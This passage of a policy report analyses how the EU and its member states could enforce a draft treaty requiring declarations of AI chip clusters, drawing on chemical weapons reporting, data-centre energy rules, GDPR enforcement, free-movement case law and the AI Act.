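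The Union is also the OPCW's largest voluntary contributor, and its members together pay about a quarter of the OPCW's regular budget, according to the Council of the EU's *Elimination of chemical weapons*. A 2021 Council decision supported the OPCW's use of satellite imagery, and in February 2024 the Union and the OPCW signed a memorandum on closer cooperation. In *Council Decision 2012/712/CFSP* (2012), the governments agreed that the Union should seek, among other things, "adequate and timely declarations" from all parties at a conference reviewing the convention. These decisions are foreign policy and do not require any company to report.

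The Union could play a similar role in a compute treaty that it did not join. It could pay for inspection equipment, coordinate its members' positions and control exports of chips. But export licences cover only the chips that leave the Union, so they would not show how many remained in a data centre in Milan.

### When exports and imports do not match

The buyer and seller both report a sale to their governments, so the OPCW can compare the figures. It calls any difference above the convention's threshold a "transfer discrepancy". The threshold for thiodiglycol is one tonne.

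Such differences are very common. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, gives the OPCW's figures for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers above the thresholds (71%) did not match. They involved 92 countries, and the rate had been similar in earlier years.

Most of the explanations for discrepancies are mundane. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) names drafting errors as one of the most frequent causes. Officials confuse tonnes with kilograms, for instance, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Companies sometimes report the weight of a whole mixture instead of the chemical in it. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's figures for one year and the importer's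 for the next.

Other mismatches arise even when everyone has followed their own country's rules. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts mixtures with more than 10% of a chemical, and the importing state counts only those with more than 30%. The first declares 25.8 tonnes and the second 21 tonnes, a gap of 4.8 tonnes. In another, both states apply the same minimum weight to each company. The exporting state declares only 1.2 tonnes because its smaller sellers stay below the minimum, but the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes. According to the Deutscher Bundestag bill, mismatches often result from different national thresholds or shipments around the new year rather than company errors.

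The OPCW's documents do not establish that the EU's single market causes mismatches. The guidance does not mention the single market, and the 2019 figures do not show how many of the 581 mismatches involved trade between EU members. The guidance does mention free ports, where a government may not know about a shipment, and exporters who name a transit country instead of the final destination. A similar mismatch could occur if an Indian company shipped thiodiglycol to Rotterdam for a customer in Germany, and India declared the Netherlands as the importer.

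The lack of a customs border probably makes mismatches harder to find and explain. When a lorry carries thiodiglycol from Mannheim to Lyon, there is no customs declaration to check the companies' reports against. Companies do file statistical returns on trade inside the Union, but small traders are exempt. Customs borders do not prevent mismatches, however, since mismatches are common worldwide. *Cefic steps up cooperation against chemicals weapons discrepancies* (Chimica Oggi-Chemistry Today, 2016) calls the problem persistent and reports that European chemical companies discussed it in 2016 with the Commission, France's national authority and the OPCW.

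Until 2024, Germany had no legal procedure for resolving mismatches and relied on companies to help voluntarily. The *Fünfte Verordnung zur Änderung der Ausführungsverordnung zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) introduced one. If France asked about an export of thiodiglycol, BAFA could require the company in Mannheim to check its figures. If they were correct, the company would have to ask its French customer to check too. If the customer had not confirmed a correction after four months and France said the mismatch remained, BAFA could demand the customer's name and address, the delivery date and the quantity. The company would then have at least four weeks to reply.

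For Schedule 2 chemicals, the procedure applies only to differences of ten tonnes or more. A nine-tonne mismatch in thiodiglycol would be nine times the OPCW's threshold, but BAFA could not use these powers to resolve it. This limit may be sensible when most mismatches are harmless. But under the draft compute agreement, a government would have five days to explain a discrepancy, so it would need the buyer's name from the start.

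### What carries over to chips

The biggest advantage of the chemical weapons model is that member states don't have to transfer any power to Brussels. A government can declare its military clusters without showing them to the Commission, and one national office can handle a site that is partly military. States have also used the model for decades, including some much smaller than Germany.

A cluster law could copy several of the German rules. The 2024 act requires both the owner of the premises and the operator of the plant to admit and assist inspectors, and according to the bill, private contracts between them must not obstruct an inspection. This would help where one company owns a data hall and another owns the servers in it. The bill would also make Germany liable if an OPCW employee leaked confidential information from a German declaration. A cloud company might be more willing to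 report its chips if it could sue its own government over a leak, but the government would take a considerable risk with a register that is shared with Washington and Beijing.

Another useful rule is to collect reports on hardware below the treaty's threshold. If each country made owners report any server with eight H100s, its authority could find smaller groups of servers that together formed a covered cluster. But many more universities and small firms would then have to report.

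Mismatches would be easier to resolve for chips than for chemicals because chips have serial numbers. If France and Italy disagreed about 400 chips, they could compare lists and find the missing ones. Chips also don't vary in concentration as chemicals do, but governments would have to convert different models into H100-equivalents. If two countries used different figures for the same chip, they might disagree about whether a cluster was covered. The technical body could prevent this by publishing a single conversion table that every national law had to follow.

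Transfers between countries would cause more trouble, because the register is updated every 90 days instead of once a year. If a company sent servers from Lyon to Milan at the end of a reporting period, they could be missing from both countries' registers or appear in both. The draft agreement's advance notice of transfers would help, but only if the French and Italian offices used the same notice and agreed on when responsibility passed from one to the other.

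A company in Vienna that wants to use thiodiglycol must take delivery of it, but the same company can rent 1,000 chips in Finland and use them from Vienna. Finland would declare the hardware, and Austria might never learn that an Austrian company was training a model on it. This would not affect the draft agreement's register, but the Finnish and Austrian authorities would have to share information about the company to collect the user data that CFG wants.

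The same applies to clusters linked across a border, like the servers in Aachen and Liège. National offices can share information without the Commission, but each needs legal permission. Under the 2024 act, German authorities may send company data to another country's national authority only if the company agrees or a German regulation allows it. A company hiding a cluster would not agree, so all 27 national laws would have to allow the exchange without consent.

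## Uneven enforcement across the single market

If all 27 member states had to make owners declare their chip clusters, some would probably produce much better registers than others. National laws might differ, as they do for chemicals, and some parliaments might pass them late. Some authorities might have too few staff or too little expertise. Some governments might also enforce the rules less strictly against companies whose investment they want to attract.

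A Union regulation would remove most differences between national laws and much of the delay in passing them, because the duty itself would apply everywhere from the same date. But regulations usually leave each state to name its authority and set its fines, and states can be late with both. A regulation would also do little about resources or leniency. It could require Ireland to give its authority enough staff, but the Irish parliament would still have to approve the funding, and a minister may still be reluctant to fine a company that is about to build a large data centre.

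### Energy reporting as a trial run

The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand to report each centre's location, owner, energy and water use, and server capacity, among other things. The duty comes from the revised Energy Efficiency Directive and a delegated regulation from the European Commission. Operators report to a national scheme if the country has one, and otherwise directly to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

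The consulting firm EY and the German research institute Borderstep analysed the first round for the Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (EY and Borderstep, 2025). They counted reports from 770 sites, or 35% of the estimated total. The table shows selected countries.

| Member state | Estimated data centres | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
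| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 member states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries contributed no usable data at all. One of them, Estonia, supplied ranges instead of exact figures for three sites.

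These shares are not compliance rates. Nobody knew how many sites were above the 500 kW threshold, so the estimated totals include smaller sites that did not have to report. Some of the sites that reported were also below the threshold, partly because Germany extended the duty to sites from 300 kW. But the differences between countries are too large for this to explain. If we count only reports from sites above 500 kW, Germany's share is still 57% and Italy's is 12%.

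Differences in legal texts cannot be the main cause either, because the delegated regulation set the same threshold and indicators for everyone. Late national laws are a more plausible cause, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. In November 2025 the Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step towards a court case, to 26 member states. According to the Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, only Czechia had notified a complete set of national laws by the 11 October deadline. By June 2026, only six states had fully transposed the directive, and seven others had transposed its data centre provisions, according to the regulatory monitoring firm Cullen International (2026).

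Yet Germany, which had the highest share of reporting sites, received a letter, and Czechia, where no site had reported, did not. The letters covered the whole directive, including targets for renovating public buildings, and the deadline came a year after the first round of reporting. They are therefore weak evidence of how well a country collects data from its data centres.

EY and Borderstep found that Ireland had struggled to set up the systems it needed to collect the data, and that Germany and the Netherlands had delivered theirs late. Ireland has roughly four times as many data centres per inhabitant as Germany, so its small administration has a lot to supervise. No country could give the researchers a full count of the data centres on its territory.

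Leniency is harder to prove. The energy figures don't show that any government deliberately let data centres off, because a low share could result from either lenient or overworked officials. Governments do sometimes favour big investors, though. In 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that Ireland had given Apple unlawful tax advantages of up to €13 billion (C-465/20 P).

### The quality of the reports

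Many of the first reports contained errors. EY and Borderstep judged only 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable. Some sites' figures implied that they had run at full load for more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. Others reported higher consumption for their IT equipment than for the whole building, according to Borderstep's Simon Hinterholzer, cited in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The measure of server capacity may also have been too vague for servers with GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use.

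Hinterholzer expected later rounds to be better. In the Netherlands, 104 sites reported in the second round, 24 more than in the first. But 27% of these sites, with 48% of the reported floor space, gave no figures for their energy use, according to *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) by Uptime Institute, a company that advises data-centre operators. Uptime's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round. Uptime could analyse the Dutch data in detail because the Netherlands had published more than any other member state.

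The Dutch list is also missing many sites. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the industry association counted 186 commercial data centres of at least 500 kW at the end of 2025. Even that count leaves out the data centres that banks, hospitals and other companies run for themselves, so it would also leave out an AI developer's private cluster.

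### What energy reports can predict about chips

European authorities would probably enforce a security treaty better than they enforce the energy scheme. Failing to report water use has few consequences, but an unreported chip cluster could bring foreign inspectors within 24 hours, so governments would give the work more staff and attention. The information is also easier to collect, because the owner of 20 chips can count them, while an operator needs meters to report the temperature of its waste heat.

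In other ways a cluster register would be harder to compile. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, so 500 kW of IT power is enough for about 390 H100s. The threshold in the draft agreement is 16 H100s. Authorities that cannot list their large data centres would have 120 days to find clusters less than a twentieth of that size. Companies that fail to report their energy use are mostly disorganised or protective of business secrets, but someone training a prohibited model would be trying to hide. The energy figures cannot be used to judge how well an authority would handle that.

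In colocation, an operator rents out space and power to customers who bring their own servers. According to EY and Borderstep, these operators often lack data on their tenants' equipment or are not allowed by contract to share it. A law that required only the building's operator to report clusters would run into almost the same problem. The owner of the chips would have to declare them, and the operator could report who its tenants were.

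### The same regulation in different hands

Member states can be late in setting up enforcement even when the law is a regulation, as happened with the AI Act. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Governments had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. Ireland named 15 authorities that September, while the German cabinet did not approve a bill giving the main role to the Federal Network Agency until February 2026. In the meantime, an AI company in Germany had the same duties as one in Ireland, but it was less clear who would check its compliance.

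Data protection law is better evidence of how regulators' resources and leniency affect enforcement, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied throughout the Union since 2018. If a company handles personal data in several member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the investigation. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Critics have long accused the commission of being slow, and of being lenient with companies that matter to the Irish economy.

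The Irish data protection authority has a mixed record. By the end of 2025 it had announced fines of more than €4 billion, far more than any other authority, but little of that money has been paid because most of the companies are appealing. In two of the best-known cases, authorities from other countries forced it to be stricter through the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. It had proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after a binding decision by the board. It had also planned not to fine Meta for transferring European data to the United States, but the board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion in 2023.

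A cluster law could borrow this arrangement and let other member states challenge a national authority's decision. But the board is slow. The WhatsApp investigation took almost three years. From April 2027, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 will give the lead authority 15 months, extendable by 12, to propose a decision in a normal cross-border case. That may be an improvement for data protection, but under the draft agreement, five registers would be due within those 15 months.

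### A cluster on both sides of the Rhine

Suppose a company has chips equivalent to 12 H100s in Strasbourg and the same amount in Kehl, the German town across the river, and connects the two sites with a 100-gigabit-per-second line. That is well above the draft agreement's 25-gigabit criterion, so the company has a covered cluster of 24 H100-equivalents. But as with the servers in Aachen and Liège, inspectors in each country would find too few chips to reach the threshold.

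If each national law counted only the chips on its own territory, a company whose linked chips were split among member states, with too few in each to trigger reporting, would not have to declare anything. An EU regulation could fix this in one sentence by making the owner count all linked chips in the Union. National laws could do the same, but they would need a common definition and a rule on which country receives the declaration.

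That helps only if the owner is honest. To check, an authority would need to know about holdings below the threshold in both countries. A central register would also miss both halves if companies reported only sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents. With a reporting threshold of eight, both sites would appear in the register, and a computer could match them by owner. The match might still fail if a French subsidiary owned one half and a German subsidiary the other, so companies would also have to name their parent company and report fast connections between sites.

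The company could also create the cluster without moving any chips. If it upgraded the line between two exempt sites from 10 to 100 gigabits per second, the sites would become one covered cluster, but a register of chips would not show the change.

Twenty-four chips are not much of a danger by themselves. At half of their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in just under five days, but would need about 16 months to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. The gap is more serious if a company repeats the trick. With 12 H100-equivalents in each of the 27 member states, it would have

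27 × 12 = 324 H100-equivalents ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 36 days.

Long distances between the sites would slow the training, perhaps a lot. But the training could take more than twice as long and still finish between two quarterly registers, and no single authority would see more than 12 chips.

### Servers on the road to Milan

The draft agreement's transfer rule would also be harder to enforce between member states than at the EU's external border. If a company wants to send eight servers with 64 H100s from Lyon to Milan, the technical body must have at least 14 days' notice and must approve the transfer. But a lorry can make the trip in a day, and no customs officer along the way has a routine reason to ask for the approval. When servers arrive from Taiwan, by contrast, the importer has to file a customs declaration, which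 officials can compare with the notice.

The Union already tracks some goods that move between member states without customs checks. Before a company sends untaxed alcohol, tobacco or fuel to another member state, it must enter the shipment in an electronic system and receive a reference code. The recipient must report its arrival, normally within five working days. If nobody does, the tax authorities know that a shipment is missing. A similar system for AI chips could record serial numbers and issue a code only after the technical body had agreed to the shipment. But it would work only if both the sending and receiving countries used it. If France required senders to report but Italy did not require recipients to, the French authority could not tell whether the 64 chips had reached Milan or gone elsewhere.

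Smugglers evade the excise system by not using it, and a dishonest chip owner could do the same. The authorities would then depend on a tip-off or on comparing registers afterwards.

### How far a state may restrict the movement of chips

A member state that enforced the 14-day rule on its own would also have to comply with single market law. Article 34 of the TFEU prohibits restrictions on imports from other member states, and Article 35 prohibits restrictions on exports to them. The Court of Justice reads these articles broadly. In 1971 it held that states may not require import or export licences for this trade even if they grant them automatically (51/71 to 54/71). In 1997 it accepted that having to file detailed statistical declarations can hinder trade, although it found the Union's rules requiring them proportionate (C-114/96). A two-week wait for permission is a much heavier burden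 than an automatic licence or a statistical declaration.

Article 36 allows exceptions, including for public security. In the most useful precedent, Luxembourg customs seized a machine for making memory circuits, bound from France to the Soviet Union, because the company sending it had no transit licence for strategic goods. The Court held in 1991 that a state may require such a licence to protect its external security, but that confiscating the goods could be disproportionate if the sender had acted in good faith (C-367/89).

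By this reasoning, a state could probably justify requiring advance notice of a shipment of 64 H100s to a data centre, but the same rule would be harder to defend for one replacement chip. The state could not rely on its treaty obligations alone, because Article 351 of the TFEU protects only treaties that a member state made before joining the Union, or before 1958 for the founding members.

Article 56 protects services in a similar way. In 2022 the Court held that Italy could make Airbnb, which is established in Ireland, report rental data and withhold tax, because the same duties applied to all such companies. But Italy could not require it to appoint a tax representative there (C-83/21). The case concerned tax, which the E-Commerce Directive does not cover, but it suggests that Article 56 itself would allow a national duty to declare clusters. A state would find it harder to require a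 foreign cloud company to open a local office for making those declarations.

Free-movement law can only remove rules that are too strict. A company in Lyon can ask a court to set aside an excessive Italian duty, but nobody can use Article 34 to make Italy hire inspectors. On its own, free-movement law would therefore make a patchwork of national rules more lenient over time.

### How fast the Commission can act

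If a member state does too little, the Commission can start an infringement action under Article 258. It sends a letter of formal notice, usually with two months to reply, and then a reasoned opinion with a further deadline. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court. The Court can normally impose a financial penalty only if the state ignores the judgment and the Commission brings a second case under Article 260(2).

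The route to a penalty can be shorter for directives. Under Article 260(3), if a state has failed to notify the national laws that put a directive into effect, the Commission can ask for a penalty the first time it takes the state to the Court. This still takes a long time. Member states had until 21 May 2025 to transpose the Union's latest renewable energy directive, and the Commission took Greece, Malta and Portugal to the Court in April 2026, according to Cullen International. The Court first imposed such a penalty in July 2019, when it ordered Belgium to pay €5,000 a day over a broadband directive it should have transposed by January 2016 (C-543/17).

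A party to the draft agreement would have five days to explain a concern, whereas a member state has about two months to reply to the Commission's first letter alone. A delay as long as Belgium's would span 14 quarterly registers, or three and a half years.

A regulation would slow part of the enforcement against member states, because Article 260(3) covers only directives. If a state failed to name an authority for a cluster regulation, the Commission would need two judgments before the Court could fine it. Companies would still have to obey the regulation in the meantime.

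Weak enforcement is harder to prove than a missing law. In 2005 the Court accepted that the Commission could sue Ireland over a general pattern of failing to control illegal waste dumping, not just over individual sites (C-494/01). The Commission had twelve complaints in that case, often from people who could see or smell the waste, but few people would notice 20 undeclared chips in a basement.

The Court can act quickly in an emergency. In July 2017 its vice-president ordered Poland to stop most logging in the Białowieża Forest one week after the Commission had asked (C-441/17 R). In principle, the Commission could seek a similar order against a state that refused to submit a register. But it must bring a case first, and it had first written to Poland in June 2016, more than a year before the order. Poland also kept logging until the Court threatened it with a penalty of at least €100,000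 a day.

### Local knowledge and central offices

Slow supervision from Brussels is a reason to give the work to a central office, but a good argument for national authorities is that they know the sites. A local council has the planning application for a new data hall, the grid company knows who has asked for a larger connection, and the police speak the same language as the technicians. This kind of knowledge may be the only way to find clusters of a few dozen chips, which look like any other servers from outside.

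The energy figures partly support this view. Germany, which has its own law, register and lower threshold, obtained far more reports than countries where operators had only the European database. Six countries supplied no usable data despite a single reporting system run from Brussels. The central database also accepted impossible figures, and EY and Borderstep were still preparing a proposal for automatic checks in mid-2025.

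EU institutions can also be late. The European Commission planned to adopt a rating scheme for data centres in the second quarter of 2026 but did not propose it until 21 September, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

Brussels also wants to attract investors. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on its cloud bill describes how the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates are promoting data centres, and repeats the aim of tripling Europe's capacity. In November 2026, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft. A central office would stop Ireland and Spain from competing for a company through lenient enforcement, but it could itself be lenient to keep the company from building in Britain.

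Secrecy is another weakness. For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), Lighthouse Reports asked all 27 member states and the Commission for the energy data. Most requests failed, some because the authority said it had no data. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), also from Lighthouse Reports, accuses the Commission of breaching a treaty on access to environmental information by withholding figures for individual sites.

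There are stronger reasons to keep a register of AI chips secret than records of water use, but secrecy would make gaps in the register harder to detect, whether the EU or a member state kept it. Outsiders could see that the Dutch energy list was incomplete because the Netherlands had published it and the industry had its own count. They couldn't check a confidential chip register this way, so the office that kept it would need manufacturers' sales records to find out what was missing.

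The case for a central office is strongest for split clusters like the one in Strasbourg and Kehl, because even perfect knowledge of one site might not reveal its connection to the other.

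## Four ways to enact the duty

The EU can centralise some of the work and leave the rest to the member states. For example, officials at a central register could match the chips in Strasbourg with those in Kehl, while French and German inspectors visited the two buildings. Any law on cluster declarations has to settle who receives them, who inspects the sites, who fines companies and who reports to the treaty body.

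The EU could amend the AI Act and have owners declare their clusters to the Commission's AI Office. It could pass a separate regulation under which national authorities supply data to one EU register. It could pass a directive and let each member state write its own law. Or the member states could join a treaty open only to states, pass 27 national laws and coordinate them in the Council.

| Design | Receives declarations | Inspects | Fines | Reports to the treaty body |
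|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended AI Act | AI Office | AI Office, with national help | Commission | Commission |
| Separate regulation | National authorities, which feed an EU register | National authorities | National authorities, within limits set by the regulation | Commission, from the EU register |
| Directive | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities, under national law | Each member state |
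| 27 national laws | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities, under national law | Each member state |

For a Union regulation, the last column applies only if the Union has joined the treaty. If only states had joined, each would have to give the treaty body its own register, even under a Union regulation. The Commission could still compile the registers for them, as it does for some governments under Euratom's side-letters.

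### What each design would need

The AI Office already has many of the necessary powers. Since July 2026 it can inspect companies on site, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties as well as fines (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). But these new powers apply to AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model or that belong to a very large online platform or search engine.

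Parliament and the Council would have to add cluster owners to the people the AI Act covers, lift its research exemption for hardware, and change a confidentiality rule. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office may use information it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not send a list of clusters to a treaty body.

Reopening the AI Act would also be risky, because an amendment about chips might attract unrelated additions, each of which would take time to negotiate. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify the Act, Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes.

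A separate regulation could be short. It would require the owner to declare each cluster to the authority of the country where the chips are, and the building's operator to name its tenants. It would count all linked chips in the Union together. It could also tie fines to the value of the undeclared chips, which would deter large owners better than a fixed sum.

This design depends on 27 governments naming an authority in time. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that delays in setting up national governance had made it harder than expected for companies to comply with the AI Act. A cluster regulation could therefore let owners file directly with the Commission until their government names an authority.

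The legislature could also put the duty in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission wants faster permits for data centres in special "acceleration zones". It would be convenient to register a planned cluster when applying for a permit, but this would not cover existing clusters.

A directive would let each country fit the duty into its existing administration. Germany might choose the office that handles chemical declarations, and Estonia might choose its cybersecurity authority. But if a country was late in passing its own law, it could not fine a company in the meantime for failing to declare its chips. In 1987 the Court of Justice held that the Netherlands could not prosecute a café for selling carbonated tap water as mineral water on the basis of a directive it had not yet transposed into national law (Case 80/86).

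If the 27 member states each passed their own law, the Council could agree on a model law and a standard form, but governments could depart from both. Without a Union law on clusters, the Commission would have little basis for suing a government that passed its law late, whereas it could sue one that transposed a directive late. National laws would, however, let governments keep control of their military declarations and start drafting without waiting for a Commission proposal.

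### Three clusters under each design

Three hypothetical sites illustrate the differences. A Dutch cloud company owns chips with the capacity of 20,000 H100s in a building that belongs to an Irish company. A university in Estonia has three eight-chip H100 servers, or 24 H100-equivalents, and uses them only for research. The French defence ministry runs its own cluster on a military base.

| Design | Commercial site in Ireland | University in Estonia | Defence ministry in France |
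|---|---|---|---|
| Amended AI Act | Once, to the AI Office | Missed if the research exemption still applies | Once, by France; missed if only the Union has joined the treaty |
| Separate regulation | Once, to the Irish authority | Once, to the Estonian authority, if the regulation covers research clusters; otherwise missed | Once, by France; missed if only the Union has joined the treaty |
| Directive | Twice if Dutch law also covers chips that Dutch companies own abroad | Missed until Estonia has transposed the directive | Once, by France; missed if only the Union has joined the treaty |
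| 27 national laws | Twice if both countries' laws cover it; missed if neither does | Missed if Estonia's law is late or covers only companies | Once, by France |

The Irish site could be missing from the registers even if both countries passed well-drafted laws on time. If Ireland required declarations only from companies established in Ireland, and the Netherlands only for chips on Dutch territory, neither law would apply. If Ireland instead covered chips on its territory and the Netherlands covered companies established there, both would report the site, and Europe would appear to have 20,000 more H100-equivalents than it does. Serial numbers would reveal the duplicate, but only to someone with both lists. A directive could prevent both errors by requiring member states to apply their laws according to the chips' location and forbidding them to add other rules.

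Missing the Irish cluster would be far more dangerous than missing the Estonian one. Running at its full speed of about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the Irish cluster could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly 14 hours. The Estonian cluster, like the one in Strasbourg and Kehl, would need about 16 months. The draft requires a complete register, but an authority that had to choose should find the large sites first.

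The university might try to avoid the duty by selling one server, which would leave it with exactly 16 H100s. But the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids parties to break up clusters to evade the rules. An implementing law should therefore count the chips an owner held on a date before the law was announced. The university could also lose its server room, because the draft lets the technical body demand that a country consolidate its chips at fewer sites.

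Whether the French cluster is declared depends mainly on who has joined the treaty. Any of the three Union laws would probably leave it out because of the defence exclusion, so France would have to declare it as a party in its own right. If the ministry rented its chips from a cloud company, both might declare them, as with the 500 chips in Frankfurt.

### How much Brussels may administer

Governments that want a central office would have to fit it into a system built mainly on national administration. Schütze (2010) compares an "American solution", in which the centre applies its own laws, with a "German solution", in which it relies on the states to apply them. The Union's founders seemed to choose the German one, since they gave the Community few express powers to decide individual cases.

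Under an exception in Article 291 of the TFEU, a law must give the Commission implementing powers where "uniform conditions" are needed. Clusters that cross borders are a good reason for such conditions. The Commission could set a single declaration form, the data format and the table for converting other chips into H100-equivalents. It used a similar power to adopt procedural rules for AI Act cases in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

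A committee of national officials supervises the Commission when it uses these powers. The Commission may not add to or change the law it is implementing, as the Court held in 2014 (C-65/13). It could decide how an owner reports the links between two sites, but only the legislature could require building operators to report as well.

The power could help with sudden changes to the size threshold. A law could define a covered cluster by the figure in force under the treaty and have the Commission publish each new figure. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt an implementing act that applies immediately and seek the committee's opinion afterwards. This would be much faster than a delegated act, which allows months for objections, but a cluster owner might argue that such an important number belongs in the law itself.

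### What an EU agency could decide

An EU agency such as ENISA, which already keeps a registry of digital companies, could run the register instead of the Commission. The main limit on this option comes from Meroni (9/56), a 1958 case in which an Italian steel company successfully challenged a levy. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run the levy scheme. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. In 1981 the Court added in Romano (98/80) that an administrative body could not adopt acts with the force of law.

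The Court relaxed these limits in 2014, in a case about short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall). Parliament and the Council had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Advocate General's warning about agencies becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". The United Kingdom argued that ESMA had too much political discretion and that Article 114 could not be the legal basis for its power.

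The Advocate General agreed that Article 114 was the wrong basis for ESMA's power, because the power went beyond harmonisation, and recommended annulling it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013). The judges disagreed. ESMA could act only if a threat crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately, and it had to consult other bodies and review its measures at least every three months (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, 2014). With these limits, the Court considered the power precise enough for judges to review. It also accepted that an agency may adopt generally applicable rules and that Article 114 can support decisions addressed to individual companies.

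An agency could therefore keep a cluster register, look for duplicates and demand missing serial numbers. These tasks involve little discretion. It could probably also fine companies according to a scale in the law, as ESMA does with credit rating agencies. But it should not decide whether a government's claim to a defence exemption is genuine, or whether Europe should ask the treaty body for a higher threshold, because those are political decisions.

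An order to switch off undeclared chips would be closer to the short-selling ban. The legislature could let an agency issue such an order if a national authority failed to act, but it should set precise conditions and require regular reviews. The AI Office does not face the Meroni problem in the same way, because it is part of the Commission and not a separate agency.

### Getting inspectors into a data hall

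Competition law shows how Commission inspections work. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission adopts a decision stating what it is investigating. Its officials may then enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National law may require a judge's permission to use force. In Roquette Frères (C-94/00), a French case decided in 2002, the Court of Justice held that the judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

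Seals would be particularly useful for chips, because they could keep servers in a room until inspectors had counted them. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million after officials found a damaged seal at one of its offices in Munich, and the company lost its appeals.

The Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, offers a useful way to divide supervision. The Commission supervises the most demanding duties of the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. It can inspect them, bring outside experts and ask for explanations of their algorithms. National authorities supervise the smaller platforms. A cluster regulation could similarly make the Commission responsible for sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents and leave the rest to national authorities. The Commission would then inspect the Dutch company's site in Ireland,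 which would reduce the risk that local officials would be lenient towards a big investor. Estonian officials would visit the university.

The new Article 75a of the AI Act follows the competition model closely. It also lets the AI Office ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf, and lets the Office recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules. Article 75a gives these powers to Commission officials, but the draft agreement would send in inspectors from a treaty body or other parties, so a cluster law would have to oblige companies to admit those inspectors as well.

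The law should also allow routine inspections without suspicion. Competition inspectors must have reasonable grounds for suspicion, but officials checking a register need to make occasional visits to owners they do not suspect. The law should expressly allow them to open server racks and read serial numbers, since a right to examine business records might not cover that.

### The 120-day deadline

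The table shows how long some Union laws took from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, for comparison with the 120 days allowed for the first register. For the NIS2 Directive, the cybersecurity law under which ENISA keeps its registry, the end date is the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

| Law | Procedure | Proposal | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Parliament and Council, then national laws | 16 December 2020 | 17 October 2024 | 1,401 |
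| AI Act | Parliament and Council | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Parliament and Council | 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 250 |
| Gas storage regulation | Parliament and Council, accelerated | 23 March 2022 | 1 July 2022 | 100 |
| SAFE defence loans | Council alone, Article 122 | 19 March 2025 | 29 May 2025 | 71 |
| Windfall levy on energy companies | Council alone, Article 122 | 14 September 2022 | 8 October 2022 | 24 |
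| Cuts in gas demand | Council alone, Article 122 | 20 July 2022 | 9 August 2022 | 20 |

If the Commission proposed a regulation only after the treaty entered into force, and the regulation took as long as the AI Act, it would miss the deadline by almost three years. The AI Act is a pessimistic comparison, because it was long, new and controversial. An amendment can be quicker. The Omnibus took about eight months, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because they wanted to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems that were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Even so, the Omnibus would have missed a 120-day deadline by more than four months.

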